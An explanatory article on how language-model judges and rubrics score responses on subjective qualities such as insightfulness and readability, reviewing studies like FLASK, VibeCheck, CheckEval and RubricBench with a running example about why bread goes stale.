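# Scoring language model responses on insightfulness, readability and other subjective qualities

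## What a fine-grained feedback model does

A fine-grained feedback model is a language model that reads another model's response and gives a comment and a score on each of several named qualities, instead of one overall grade. Developers use the scores to compare models, find their weaknesses, and train them. Some qualities, such as factual accuracy, have right answers that someone could in principle look up, but insightfulness and readability depend on the reader. Human raters often disagree about these two qualities, so it is hard to say what a correct score would be.

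Suppose a user asks a chatbot why bread goes stale faster in the fridge than on the counter, and the chatbot answers:

> Bread goes stale mostly because its amylopectin recrystallises, which happens fastest a few degrees above freezing. A fridge therefore makes even a wrapped loaf go stale faster. A freezer almost stops the process, and a toaster reverses it for a while by melting the crystals. Drying out plays no part in staling.

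A feedback model might return this:

| Aspect | Comment | Score (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Insightfulness | Explains the fridge, the freezer and the toaster by one cause, so the reader can work out where to keep a loaf. | 4 |
| Readability | Short sentences in a sensible order, but "amylopectin" and "retrogradation" go unexplained. | 3 |
| Factual accuracy | Right about the crystals. Wrong about drying: an unwrapped loaf also loses water. | 4 |

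Each row deals with one *aspect*, a named quality with its own score. The *rubric* is the written criteria a rater, human or model, uses to assign that score. A good rubric has a *level description* for each score, a sentence that defines the number. The description for a 3 on readability might be "A general reader follows the main point but has to look up a word or two." Without these descriptions, a 3 means only "middling", which each rater will interpret differently. Education researchers reserve the word "rubric" for instruments that have level descriptions, and call a 1 to 5 scale without them a rating scale. People who work on language models use the word more loosely and also apply it to lists of yes/no questions.

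A model that scores responses is called a *judge*, a term that became common with *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). A feedback model is a judge that writes comments and treats each aspect separately, and many judges do neither. In a *pairwise comparison*, the judge sees two responses to the same question and picks the better one, overall or on one aspect. A *pointwise score* rates a single response, like the 4 for insightfulness above. Comparisons can catch small differences that pointwise scores miss, but the number of possible comparisons grows quickly. Ten responses need ten pointwise scores but make 45 pairs. Zheng and colleagues think pointwise scores are more likely than comparisons to change when a different judge is used.

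Whichever format they choose, developers can also give the judge a *reference answer*, a good response to compare against. This helps a great deal when a question has one right answer. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, judge pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, with each pair shown in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 judgments with the plain prompt and in 3 of 20 with a reference answer. A reference answer is less reliable for judging insightfulness, because it shows only one way of being insightful and the judge may mark down a response that is insightful in a different way.

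### Holistic, analytic and atomic rubrics

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) adopts three types of rubric from educational assessment, which differ in how finely they divide quality. A *holistic* rubric gives the whole response one grade. If the bread answer got a 4, nobody could tell whether it lost a point for the jargon or for the mistake about drying. An *analytic* rubric gives one grade per aspect, as in the table. An *atomic* rubric breaks quality down into *checklist items*, each narrow enough to answer yes or no, such as "Does the response say that refrigeration speeds up staling?" or "Does it explain every technical term it uses?" The first is a *question-specific criterion*, useless for any other prompt, while the second could be used with almost any prompt.

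A rubric that lists several qualities is still holistic, not analytic, if the judge gives only one overall score. For example, a sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has the judge rate a response from 1 to 10 "for helpfulness, accuracy, and clarity" and return a single integer. The prompt leaves the weighting of the three qualities to the judge.

Even with separate grades, a rater's impression of one quality can affect the grade for another. For example, a rater who likes the prose may grade factual accuracy too generously. This is called the halo effect. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents open-source software that guards against it by putting each criterion to the judge in a separate call, so three judges and six criteria require eighteen calls per response. Rao and Callison-Burch tested it on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations with reference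 labels for six criteria, using Google's Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. On factual accuracy, a yes/no criterion, the judge matched the reference label 87% of the time. On four graded qualities (satisfaction, helpfulness, naturalness and specificity), it matched the exact grade only 38 to 58% of the time but was within one step 85 to 93% of the time.

A judge with two options will pick the right one by luck more often than a judge with several, which can make yes/no criteria look more reliable than they are. Researchers therefore prefer an *agreement coefficient*, which measures how far raters agree beyond chance. A coefficient of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance level and anything below 0 is worse than chance. Naturalness, a graded criterion, had a higher coefficient (0.72) than factual accuracy, the only yes/no criterion (0.64). The comparison is imperfect, because the coefficient for graded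 criteria gave partial credit for near misses, and a single yes/no criterion is weak evidence about yes/no criteria in general. How fine-grained a rubric is affects how much a user learns from the score, but whether it also makes the score more trustworthy has to be checked for each criterion.

### What makes a quality subjective

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines a quality as subjective when no single judgement of it is correct, because the answer depends on the judge's standards. Its examples are whether a response is interesting, detailed enough or suitably cautious. A home baker might give the bread answer a 5 for insightfulness, while a food chemist who learned about starch crystals as a student might give it a 2, and neither would be wrong. Whether an unwrapped loaf loses water is a factual question, which the two could settle by weighing one.

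The loaf also shows why disagreement alone does not prove that a quality is subjective. People and models also disagree about things that evidence can settle. Cao and colleagues had 21 judges compare pairs of responses, both overall and on 87 separate attributes. Factual accuracy is not a matter of taste, yet when two judges picked different overall winners, they agreed on which response was more accurate only 64% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. They agreed on harmfulness 92% of the time. Part of this gap arises because accuracy weighs heavily in the overall choice, so judges who differ on the winner also tend to differ on accuracy.

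Raters can also disagree because of how a question is worded. For *Towards an Automatic Turing Test* (2017), researchers paid crowdworkers to rate chatbot replies from 1 to 5 on several aspects. The agreement coefficient was 0.12 for specificity and 0.05 for background information, barely above chance. The researchers suspected that the workers had trouble understanding the terms, and rewrote the survey with plainer questions such as "How common is the response?"

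*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compares two judges with experts on 320 summaries using Krippendorff's alpha, a common agreement coefficient. On fluency, alpha was below zero for both judges. The rubric is a likely cause, because it required a fluent summary to be free of formatting problems, and every summary in the set was in lower case. A judge that applied the rubric literally would have marked down text that the experts found acceptable. But alpha for fluency was also below zero for untrained human raters, so the rubric is probably not the whole explanation.

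Judges who prefer different responses can still agree about the qualities of each. Cao and colleagues describe a pair of responses about working out at home. Nineteen judges split 8 to 11 over which was better, but all 19 found response B more specific, and all 18 whose verdict on insightfulness stayed the same when the order of the responses changed found A more insightful. They saw the same qualities in the two responses and differed over which mattered more. An overall grade would have hidden this, which is the best argument for scoring aspects separately.

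The argument is limited because a feedback model has to give a response a score, and it is easier to say which of two responses is more insightful than to agree that one of them deserves a 4.

### From essay marking to training signal

Teachers faced these problems long before there were chatbots. In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (1961), Diederich, French and Carlton had 53 readers grade 300 essays by college freshmen on a nine-point scale. The readers were English teachers, scientists, editors, lawyers and business executives. They had no common standard to follow, because the study was meant to show how people grade without one. Every essay received at least five different grades, and 94% received at least seven of the nine. The median correlation between two readers' grades was 0.31, where 0 means the grades are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly.

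Diederich and colleagues attributed more than half of the variation in grades to chance or to the quirks of single readers. In the rest, they found substantial agreement about general merit and five "schools of thought", groups of readers who shared a standard. The variation was therefore partly noise and partly real disagreement about what good writing is, and the two needed different remedies.

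Some testing bodies averaged the holistic grades of three or more readers. Others trained readers on a common rubric, or had them grade traits such as organisation and wording one at a time. Holistic grading spread quickly through American schools from the mid-1970s, but critics kept complaining that students and teachers could learn little from a single number about what to fix.

Chatbot research went through something similar, but faster. Some early work asked about separate qualities. *LaMDA* (2022), on a family of dialogue models from Google, asked crowdworkers whether a reply was sensible, specific and interesting. "Interesting" covered anything insightful, unexpected or witty, and workers who were unsure had to choose "not interesting".

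A single score for overall preference became standard. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI had about 40 contractors rank between four and nine responses to the same prompt. They used the rankings to train a *reward model*, whose scores are used to train another model. The reward model gives each response one number, and the difference between two numbers represents the log-odds that a person would prefer one response to the other. A difference of 1 means that a person would prefer the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time. The contractors also gave yes-or-no labels for particular faults, such as invented facts. Those labels helped to evaluate the finished model, but the reward used to train it was a single number.

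In 2023, Zheng and colleagues showed that GPT-4 agreed with people's overall preferences in more than 80% of cases, about as often as people agreed with each other. That same year, other researchers began to score specific qualities instead of overall preference. In *FLASK*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2023) scored twelve skills separately, including insightfulness and readability. In *Prometheus*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) trained an open model to comment on responses and score them using whatever rubric the user supplied.

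Rubrics were first used for evaluation and later for training, mainly because many tasks lack an answer key. A program can check a sum or run a piece of code, but it cannot check medical advice. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a model write 7 to 20 checklist items for each medical or scientific prompt, based on a reference answer, and rewarded the model being trained for satisfying them. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics by physicians, their best version scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than a model rewarded with a plain 1 to 10 grade from a judge. Much of that gain came from the reference answers, since a model trained on 1 to 10 grades did almost as well when the judge could see the reference answer. Question-specific items worked better than a fixed list of generic ones. The best version was still partly holistic,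 because the judge read all the items and then gave one overall grade.

By August 2026 there was enough work of this kind for *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) to sort it into families, from fixed principles that apply to every prompt to criteria that change as the model improves during training. Most of these methods still produce a single number, because the usual training algorithms need one, and this discards information. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) points out that two responses can pass quite different sets of rubric items and earn the same reward.

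Current models evaluate about as well as human evaluators, at least in some settings. For *InsightPro* (2026), a study of automated research, three experts scored 72 machine-generated research ideas on six aspects. The experts' scores correlated with one another at 0.57 on average, and the scores from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correlated with the experts' at 0.59. The correlation was 0.43 for Qwen3.8-27B, a weaker model. Experts and models alike had the most trouble agreeing on soundness, even though few people would consider it subjective.

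## Choosing the qualities and describing each score

To choose which qualities to score, researchers have written general taxonomies meant to suit any prompt, listed the qualities that matter in one kind of task, and searched records of people's preferences to find qualities that seem to have influenced them. They then have to say what each score means, which for insightfulness and readability is harder than choosing the names.

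### A general taxonomy: FLASK

FLASK, a 2023 evaluation method, uses a taxonomy of four abilities divided into twelve skills. Ye and colleagues took an existing classification of the skills needed for question answering and reading comprehension and adapted it to chatbots.

| Ability | Skills |
|---|---|
| Logical thinking | Logical robustness, logical correctness, logical efficiency |
| Background knowledge | Factuality, commonsense understanding |
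| Problem handling | Comprehension, insightfulness, completeness, metacognition |
| User alignment | Readability, conciseness, harmlessness |

(Metacognition here means admitting uncertainty, or the limits of what the model can do.)

Ye and colleagues collected 1,740 prompts from 122 datasets. Few prompts call for all twelve skills (an arithmetic problem doesn't need an original answer, for example), so they gave GPT-4 each prompt with a reference answer and the skill definitions, and had it choose the relevant skills. At first GPT-4 could choose any number, and it assigned skills such as readability and comprehension to most of the prompts, because nearly any response benefits from them. Ye and colleagues then limited it to the three most essential skills. They also shuffled the list of skills for every prompt, because GPT-4's choices depended partly on the order.

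Human labellers checked the skills GPT-4 chose for 200 prompts and accepted 95.22% of the choices. They could reject a skill, but they did not pick three skills of their own. The result therefore shows that GPT-4 rarely chose an irrelevant skill, but not how often it left out a more important one.

The limit of three also affects what the averages mean. FLASK scores readability only when it makes the top three, as it might for a request to write a LinkedIn profile. For the question about bread in the fridge, GPT-4 might well choose factuality, commonsense understanding and completeness, and the answer would then get no readability score even though it left "amylopectin" unexplained. A model's average readability score therefore covers only prompts that call for good writing, and may not reflect how readable its responses are in general.

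### Dimensions for one kind of task

A developer who cares about only one kind of task can use a shorter list of qualities. StepFun's *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes both a model that writes research reports and a Chinese-language benchmark for comparing it with its rivals. On the benchmark's 70 general questions, evaluators read two reports on the same question without knowing which systems wrote them. They say which is better and score both on information completeness, content depth, requirement fitness (whether the report does what the user wanted) and readability.

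A research report is of little use if it is inaccurate, but accuracy is not on the list. StepFun left it out because checking every claim in a long report took too much labour and was often unreliable. Its evaluators check only the most important conclusions and figures, and count any errors under requirement fitness.

Because all the prompts ask for the same kind of product, StepFun can also tell its evaluators how to balance the dimensions. They should give more weight to completeness when the user wants a survey of a subject, and to depth when the user wants an analysis.

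### Aspects found in preference data

Both kinds of list depend on someone knowing in advance what matters. Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *VibeCheck*, tried to find out from data instead. They began with records in which two models had answered the same prompt and a person had chosen the better answer. Their procedure has four steps:

1. GPT-4o reads small batches of answer pairs and proposes axes on which the two models differ, such as "formal to friendly".
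2. Two cheaper models act as judges and decide which answer in each pair is higher on each axis. Each judge sees every pair in both orders, and a verdict that changes with the order counts as a tie.
3. The researchers drop any axis on which the two models barely differ or on which the judges agree too little. Their cut-off for agreement is 0.2 on Cohen's kappa, an agreement coefficient for two raters.
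4. GPT-4o looks at the pairs where the remaining axes fail to tell the models apart and proposes new axes, and the cycle starts again.

A simple statistical model then predicts people's choices from the judges' verdicts. Dunlap and colleagues applied the procedure to votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare anonymous models. They wanted to know why users liked Meta's Llama 3 70B about as much as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which did better on standard tests. Llama's answers were funnier, used more formatting and examples, and commented less on ethics, and users tended to prefer answers with these traits.

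The axes identified which model had written an answer about 80% of the time, but they predicted the user's choice only 61% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. A baseline list of ten axes written by GPT-4o also predicted 61% of choices, though the search described the differences between the models in more detail.

Dunlap and colleagues also compared their method with an earlier study in which 200 people had described how ChatGPT's answers differed from human ones. The method found most of the same differences but missed ChatGPT's tendency to make up facts and its habit of sticking strictly to the question, both of which are harder to spot than a formal tone. The third step also removes insightfulness from the list if two models are equally insightful, however much readers care about it. The results vary from run to run, which makes it harder to track the same aspects over time.

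*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that represents each text as a few active features from a large set. The paper distinguishes between the preferences a dataset can measure and those its raters express. If the two responses in every pair are equally insightful, we can't learn from the raters' choices how much they value insight. In each of the seven datasets examined, a small number of features that people could understand accounted for most of the preference signal. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* applies the same technique to six datasets and attributes much of the preference signal to five to ten concepts. One of these, "provides a multi-paragraph response using headers", is far more concrete than "readable", but a person still has to decide whether headers make a response more readable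 or just longer.

*Inverse Constitutional AI* describes a method that produces something closer to a rubric. The method compresses a set of preferences into written principles, which are tested by how well a language model can use them to reconstruct the original choices.

The qualities that matter also vary with the request. In Dunlap and colleagues' data, humour and emotional expression were associated with preferred answers to writing prompts but with rejected answers to technical ones. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) describes a reward model with 20 specialised parts, which learns from preference data which part should handle each case. One part specialised in a type of prompt (requests for advice or feedback on a personal, professional or academic challenge) rather than a quality of the response. These findings support Ye and colleagues' decision to choose skills for each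 prompt.

Preference data are probably most useful for checking a list of qualities that someone has already written. They show what sways people, including things a developer may not want to reward, such as bold type.

### Describing each score

Having chosen insightfulness and readability as aspects, Ye and colleagues had to define them. An insightful response in FLASK is "creative, original or novel", and may offer a new perspective or a new interpretation of known facts. A readable response is coherent, well organised and "structured to promote readability", which is circular. The level descriptions, shortened here, run as follows:

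| Score | Insightfulness | Readability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overly simplistic, with no originality | Completely unclear |
| 2 | Commonplace ideas | Ambiguous or disorganised enough to seriously affect comprehension |
| 3 | Some may find it original, "but others may find it ordinary or uninspiring" | Some unclear parts, or organisation that could be improved |
| 4 | Some innovative ideas that need thought but are not very surprising | Generally understandable, "but could be further optimized for readability" |
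| 5 | Surprisingly creative ideas that are hard to think of | Clear, well organised and effortless to follow |

The 3 for insightfulness describes the response's audience, while the other four levels describe the response itself. A rater who finds the bread answer ordinary could give it a 2 because they think its ideas are commonplace, or a 3 because they think a home baker might be impressed. Two raters who both give a 3 may even have opposite opinions of the answer and agree only that other people would disagree about it. Their scores would look the same as those of raters who thought the answer was middling.

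The descriptions also don't specify who has to be surprised, or that the surprising idea has to be true. The most surprising sentence in the bread answer is the last one, which makes the mistaken claim about drying out. A judge who followed the wording literally could raise the insightfulness score for that claim and penalize the error only under factuality, if factuality was one of the three skills chosen for that prompt.

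The readability scale is hard to apply at the top. Almost any text "could be further optimized", so a strict rater might never give a 5, while a generous one could give it to any clear response. Most responses fall in this part of the scale. With GPT-4 as the judge, eight models averaged between 4.57 and 4.86 for readability, compared with 2.80 to 3.80 for insightfulness. The differences between models in readability therefore depend mostly on the choice between 4 and 5, and the rubric gives little guidance on that choice. This may help explain why human raters agreed less about readability than about any of the other eleven skills.

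Level descriptions can be more precise. Here is a possible new version of the 3 for insightfulness:

> The response includes at least one correct and relevant point that the user did not ask for, such as an underlying cause or a consequence for another case. Every such point also appears in a standard encyclopedia article on the subject.

A 4 would then require a point that the encyclopedia article lacks. The user asked only about the fridge and the counter, so the remarks about the freezer and the toaster count as points beyond the question. If the article mentions both, the home baker and the food chemist should each give the response a 3, whatever they knew beforehand.

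The 4 for readability could become:

> A general reader understands every sentence on the first reading without looking anything up. At least one sentence repeats an earlier point or comes in the wrong place.

A rater who gives a 4 instead of a 5 now has to point to the sentence that lowered the score. The bread answer cannot get a 4 because a general reader would have to look up "amylopectin".

These versions should make raters more consistent, but they measure something narrower. The new 3 for insightfulness defines originality as absence from an encyclopedia, so a response gets no credit for arranging familiar facts in a revealing way. It also doesn't record whether a response divides its readers, which Ye and colleagues' version was meant to do. Under the new 4 for readability, dull prose with no faults would earn a 5. Raters can still disagree about whether a general reader knows the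 word "recrystallises", although they would now have the same imaginary reader in mind. A developer who wants to know what readers enjoy may do better to keep the vaguer wording and collect more ratings.

Changing the number of levels does not avoid the problem. When StepFun asked evaluators to give research reports an overall score from 0 to 10, the scores varied widely from person to person. On a scale from 0 to 3, evaluators could not express real differences between reports. StepFun also tried grading separate criteria as fully, partially or not satisfied, and judges agreed least with one another and with human experts on "partially satisfied". Middle levels are difficult because they cover different kinds of response, such as one that does everything fairly well and one that does half of it perfectly.

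### One word for several qualities

StepFun's criteria and FLASK both cover insight and readability but define them differently. In StepFun's criteria, insight is one of three parts of content depth, alongside specific data and logical deduction. An insightful report makes the critical points and reaches valuable conclusions, but it doesn't have to be novel. RACE, another method for scoring research reports, uses "insight" for the analysis of causes, impacts and trends. A report that correctly traced a fall in sales to a change in tax law could do well by either StepFun's or RACE's standard and still get a 2 in FLASK if every analyst in the industry had already said so.

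The same quality can also go by different names. The ready-made list in *VibeCheck* has an axis for creativity and originality, from predictable answers to novel ideas, which is close to what Ye and colleagues call insightfulness. Its axis for detail and elaboration, from shallow answers to thorough and nuanced ones, is more like StepFun's content depth.

Definitions of readability vary too. StepFun's evaluators look for headings, bold type, summaries, examples and, for complex material, charts. In FLASK, Ye and colleagues define readability only by clarity, coherence and organisation, and score conciseness as a separate skill. Three well-made paragraphs with no headings could earn a 5 in FLASK and lose marks with StepFun. A summary at the end might raise a response's score with StepFun but lose it a point for conciseness in FLASK.

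Comparing "insight scores" from two benchmarks means little without reading both rubrics. This is easier to overlook when the judge is a language model, because a model given only the word "insightful" will still return a score, based on whatever meaning it learned in training.

### Overlap between aspects

In their survey of rubrics, Chen and colleagues list mutual independence as a defining property of a rubric's criteria. StepFun aimed for this but concedes that its dimensions "cannot, in practice, be fully disentangled". Its evaluators must focus on one dimension at a time and ignore the rest. Ye and colleagues have their judge score three skills in one reply and similarly instruct it to keep the scores "orthogonal", meaning that one should not influence another.

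A correlation table is a simple way to look for overlap between qualities. The table below shows the correlations between four FLASK skills, calculated from the average scores that Ye and colleagues published for eight models.

| | Completeness | Readability | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insightfulness | 0.94 | 0.73 | −0.06 |
| Completeness | | 0.76 | 0.05 |
| Readability | | | 0.44 |

Insightfulness and completeness are almost indistinguishable at this level, although their definitions have little in common. There are at least three possible reasons: GPT-4, the judge, may show the halo effect; both scores may depend on a third factor, such as length; or better models may be better at both.

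Length plays a part in some scores. Across twelve models, Ye and colleagues found that a model's average response length had a correlation of 0.76 with its score for insightfulness and 0.74 with completeness, but only 0.15 with logical correctness. A complete answer usually has to be longer, but the definition of insightfulness does not require length. Still, a longer response has more room for ideas, so the correlation does not prove that the judge confused length with insight.

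A researcher can separate these explanations by changing one property of a response and seeing which scores change. Ye and colleagues had GPT-3.5 make its answers to the hardest prompts wordier without changing their content. They checked how often GPT-4 gave the same score as before, leaving out completeness and conciseness, which ought to depend on length. GPT-4's scores changed most often when it gave one overall grade, less often with a rubric for each skill, and least often with criteria written for the particular question, though even then the added words changed some scores.

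With several raters, the correlation table can show the halo effect more directly. Suppose one rater's insightfulness scores correlate at 0.7 with their own readability scores, but at only 0.4 with another rater's readability scores. Both raters read the same responses, so the extra 0.3 must come from something about the first rater, such as a general liking for certain responses. This comparison needs scores for individual responses, because averages like those in the table above hide the effect.

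Other evidence suggests that judges can tell aspects apart. In the study of 87 attributes by Cao and colleagues, two judges who preferred the same response agreed on 91.9% of the attribute comparisons, and two who preferred different responses still agreed on 85.9%. The second figure would be close to zero if a judge's overall preference dictated its view of every attribute. However, Cao and colleagues asked about each attribute separately and left out verdicts that changed when they swapped the order of the responses. Judges that score several aspects in one reply, as in FLASK, may mix them up more.

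Telling raters to judge each aspect separately cannot help when the definitions overlap. StepFun gives the example of a legal report with one criterion for citing the legal basis and another for citing the relevant laws. A careful rater would give the same verdict on both, counting the same quality twice. Merging the two criteria or rewriting one fixes this.

The way a model writes can also raise one score while lowering another. When StepFun prompted its model to use fewer lists and offer deeper insights, the model often stopped writing too early and left things out, so depth went up as completeness went down. With a correlation as high as the 0.94 above, merging the two aspects would change little in a ranking of models. But a developer who wanted to fix StepFun's model would need both scores, because a combined score could have stayed the same despite these changes.

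## Breaking a quality into smaller checks, and letting a model write them

Even with a description of each level, a rater still has to weigh several things at once. A 3 for readability can mean that a response uses jargon or that its points come in a confusing order. A checklist breaks that judgement into yes/no questions, and the score is usually the share answered yes. Checklist items tailored to a prompt have to be written anew for each one, which takes experts a long time, so developers often have a language model write them.

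### Two checklists for one question

Here are some possible items for the question "Why does bread go stale faster in the fridge?" The verdicts are for the short answer about amylopectin quoted earlier.

| Aspect | Checklist item | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Readability | Does the response answer the question in its first two sentences? | Yes |
| Readability | Does it explain every term that a general reader would have to look up? | No |
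| Readability | Is every sentence shorter than 25 words? | Yes |
| Readability | Is it clear what every "it" and "this" refers to? | Yes |
| Readability | Does it make each point only once? | Yes |
| Insightfulness | Does it say that bread stales fastest just above freezing? | Yes |
| Insightfulness | Does it explain by the same cause why a freezer keeps bread fresh? | Yes |
| Insightfulness | Does it mention that toasting reverses staling for a while? | Yes |
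| Insightfulness | Does it offer a perspective the user is unlikely to have considered? | Depends on the user |
| Insightfulness | Does it go beyond the obvious? | Depends on the judge |

The readability items work fairly well. Two raters who disagreed about one could usually settle it by pointing to a sentence, and all five items would suit nearly any other prompt.

Adding up the verdicts is harder. *AutoChecklist* (Zhou and Tan, 2026), an open-source library of checklist methods, converts a result to the 1 to 5 scale by multiplying the share of yeses by four and adding one. That formula gives the bread answer 4.2 for readability, although the example feedback model gave it a 3. The unexplained word is in the sentence that contains the whole explanation, but the formula counts it the same as an unclear pronoun. A developer can weight the items differently, but then has to decide how much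 a missing definition matters, which is the kind of judgement the checklist was supposed to replace.

The insightfulness items have a deeper problem. The first three specify the insight in advance, so any judge can check them, but they only measure whether the response contains facts that the checklist's author had already thought of. Another response might point out that leftover rice hardens in the fridge for the same reason. Many readers would find that more insightful than the remark about the toaster, but these items would give it no credit. The last two items could credit the point about rice, but they only repeat the original question with fewer possible answers.

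One compromise is to describe the form of an insight without naming its content: "Does the response give a cause that also explains something the user did not ask about?" The freezer, the toaster and the rice would all pass, but so would the true but dull remark that bread goes stale quickly in a cold garage. The item also misses other kinds of insight, such as noticing that the question rests on a false assumption.

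In their survey of rubrics, Chen and colleagues associate yes/no items with instruction-following and factual accuracy, where a judge can verify each item objectively. Much of readability is objective enough for a checklist to be useful, but insightfulness mostly isn't.

### From subquestions to yes/no checklists

Ye and colleagues used question-specific criteria in 2023 for FLASK-HARD, the 89 most difficult prompts in FLASK, because they worried that a fixed rubric would not score these reliably. The prompts included predicting checkmates in chess and solving advanced mathematics problems. GPT-4 wrote up to five subquestions for each prompt, each tied to one of the skills already chosen for that prompt. The researchers then deleted duplicates and subquestions irrelevant to the skill. The judge still gave a score from 1 to 5, but based it on how well the response satisfied the subquestions.

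The best proprietary models of the time scored up to 50% lower on some skills than they did on FLASK as a whole. This is weak evidence about the subquestions, because the prompts were harder too. The test with padded answers is better evidence, since GPT-4's scores changed least when it had criteria written for the particular question.

TICK, which Cook and colleagues published in 2024, replaces the 1 to 5 score with a checklist. A model reads the prompt and writes two to eight yes/no questions, a judge answers them for each response, and the score is the share of yes answers. Zhou and Tan tried the method on 100 pairs of responses from a standard benchmark, with GPT-5 mini writing the questions and GPT-5 answering them. The preferred response scored higher in 75 pairs, lower in 10 and the same in 15. Ties are hard to avoid with short checklists because they allow few distinct scores; five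 questions, for example, allow only six.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *CheckEval*, leave the first steps to people:

1. People divide an aspect into parts, following its published definition. For summaries, they divide fluency into formatting, grammar, completeness and readability.
2. They write a yes/no question for each part, such as "Are all words in the sentence spelled correctly?"
3. GPT-4o adds related questions and more detailed ones, such as whether proper nouns are spelled correctly.
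4. A model removes questions that repeat others, belong to a different aspect, or would not indicate better writing if the answer were yes.
5. The judge answers the remaining questions, and the score is the share of yeses.

Lee and colleagues kept people in charge of the first step because models tended to depart from the definitions, for instance by mixing up fluency and coherence.

With these checklists, the average agreement among twelve judge models rose by 0.45. Agreement with people improved less consistently. On summaries, the correlation between GPT-4o's scores and human ratings rose from 0.32 with a widely used 1 to 5 method to 0.50 with the checklist, while GPT-4 Turbo's rose only from 0.51 to 0.52. Judges will agree more when they all answer the same narrow questions, even if those questions don't measure the quality well.

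The same caution applies to *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical research questions. *OpenBioRQ* replaced scores on a few abstract dimensions with a fixed checklist of five to eight items per question, which raised the correlation between judge models from 0.35 to 0.82, but it did not measure agreement with human experts.

When the items are narrow, people usually agree on them, and models usually agree with people. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), which tests models on designing software specifications, two people independently gave 852 yes/no verdicts and agreed on 89.6% of them (agreement coefficient 0.75). A single model judgement agreed with a person 89.9% of the time (coefficient 0.74).

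Results are weaker for vaguer qualities. Zhou and Tan also tried the CheckEval method on 100 summaries that experts had rated. The checklist scores correlated with the experts' ratings at 0.81 for fluency but only 0.54 for relevance. To judge relevance, a rater has to decide what matters in the original article, which is more like recognising an insight than checking spelling.

Checklists don't always help. Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, tested eight judge models with six ways of generating checklists. In pairwise comparisons, six of the eight judges did worst with no checklist. But when scoring from 1 to 5, four did worse with a basic checklist than with any other option, including no checklist. The researchers also tried using a checklist only when a judge's repeated verdicts were inconsistent.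 This made a statistically significant difference in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and checklist method for pairwise comparisons, and in none for 1 to 5 scores.

The human scores may be part of the problem. The three experts' scores correlated with one another at only 0.35 on the easier prompts and 0.52 on the harder ones, so the judges were measured against an inconsistent standard. Many items that correlated little with the experts' scores still resembled criteria that people had written for the same prompts. Furuhashi and colleagues take this as a sign that people apply their criteria inconsistently. Some sensible items may also have failed to correlate with the scores because every response satisfied them.

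### Writing criteria and then refining them

Criteria that a model writes from the prompt alone can make a judge less accurate. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, 2026) had GPT-4o use different rubrics to choose the better of two responses. They tested it on JudgeBench, a set of hard questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, and on a large collection of votes from Chatbot Arena. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

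| Rubric | JudgeBench | Chatbot Arena votes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9 | 55.2 |
| Written with sample responses in view | 66.8 | 64.7 |
| Written with samples, then refined | 73.3 | 73.7 |

Showing the model some responses when it wrote the rubrics made a large difference, probably because it could then write checks for the ways answers to a question vary. On the Chatbot Arena votes, which are closer to a matter of taste, GPT-4o still did slightly worse with these rubrics than with none. Only the refined rubrics helped on both sets.

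To refine a rubric, Shen and colleagues start with eight sample responses to the prompt. If more than two of them satisfy a criterion, they assume it is too broad and have the model split it into narrower ones. They discard criteria that largely repeat others, as well as any that favour the responses of a weak model, Llama 3 8B, over those of GPT-4o. The cycle stops after 15 rejected proposals, when the average list has grown from about 7 criteria to about 20. They then set the weights so that criteria whose verdicts tend to coincide do not dominate the total.

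They derive an upper limit on how often the judge picks the wrong response, which shows why overlap matters so much. The limit depends on how strongly the criteria point towards the better response, compared with the variance of their combined errors. Suppose a rubric has *m* equally informative and equally weighted criteria, and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*. The rubric is then worth only *m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) independent criteria. With a correlation of 0.5, twenty criteria are worth fewer than two independent ones. A long checklist can therefore add very little, for example if a judge who likes a response tends to say yes to everything.

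Two parts of the procedure could cause trouble with subjective qualities. The rule about the weaker model would remove a sound criterion about plain language if that model wrote more plainly than the stronger one. The sample responses also limit which insights the rubric is likely to contain, since the best idea may be one that none of the eight samples had. The quality of the samples mattered on JudgeBench, where accuracy with the refined rubrics was 73.3% when half the samples came from GPT-4o and half from Gemini 2.5 Pro, but 62.3% when they all came from GPT-4o.

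### How generated rubrics compare with human ones

A judge can fail because its rubric is bad or because it applies a good rubric badly. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, separated the two by swapping rubrics between people and models. They collected 1,147 difficult pairs of responses, including many in which the worse response was much longer, better formatted or more confident. Experts wrote two to ten yes/no items for each prompt without seeing the responses. On a random sample of 100 pairs, two people and a Gemini model chose the better response this often:

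| Rater | With human-written rubrics | With generated rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92% | 61% |
| Gemini | 83% | 54% |

Guessing would give 50%. Results differed by about 30 percentage points between rubrics and by less than 10 between raters. People using a generated rubric did much worse than the model did using a human-written rubric.

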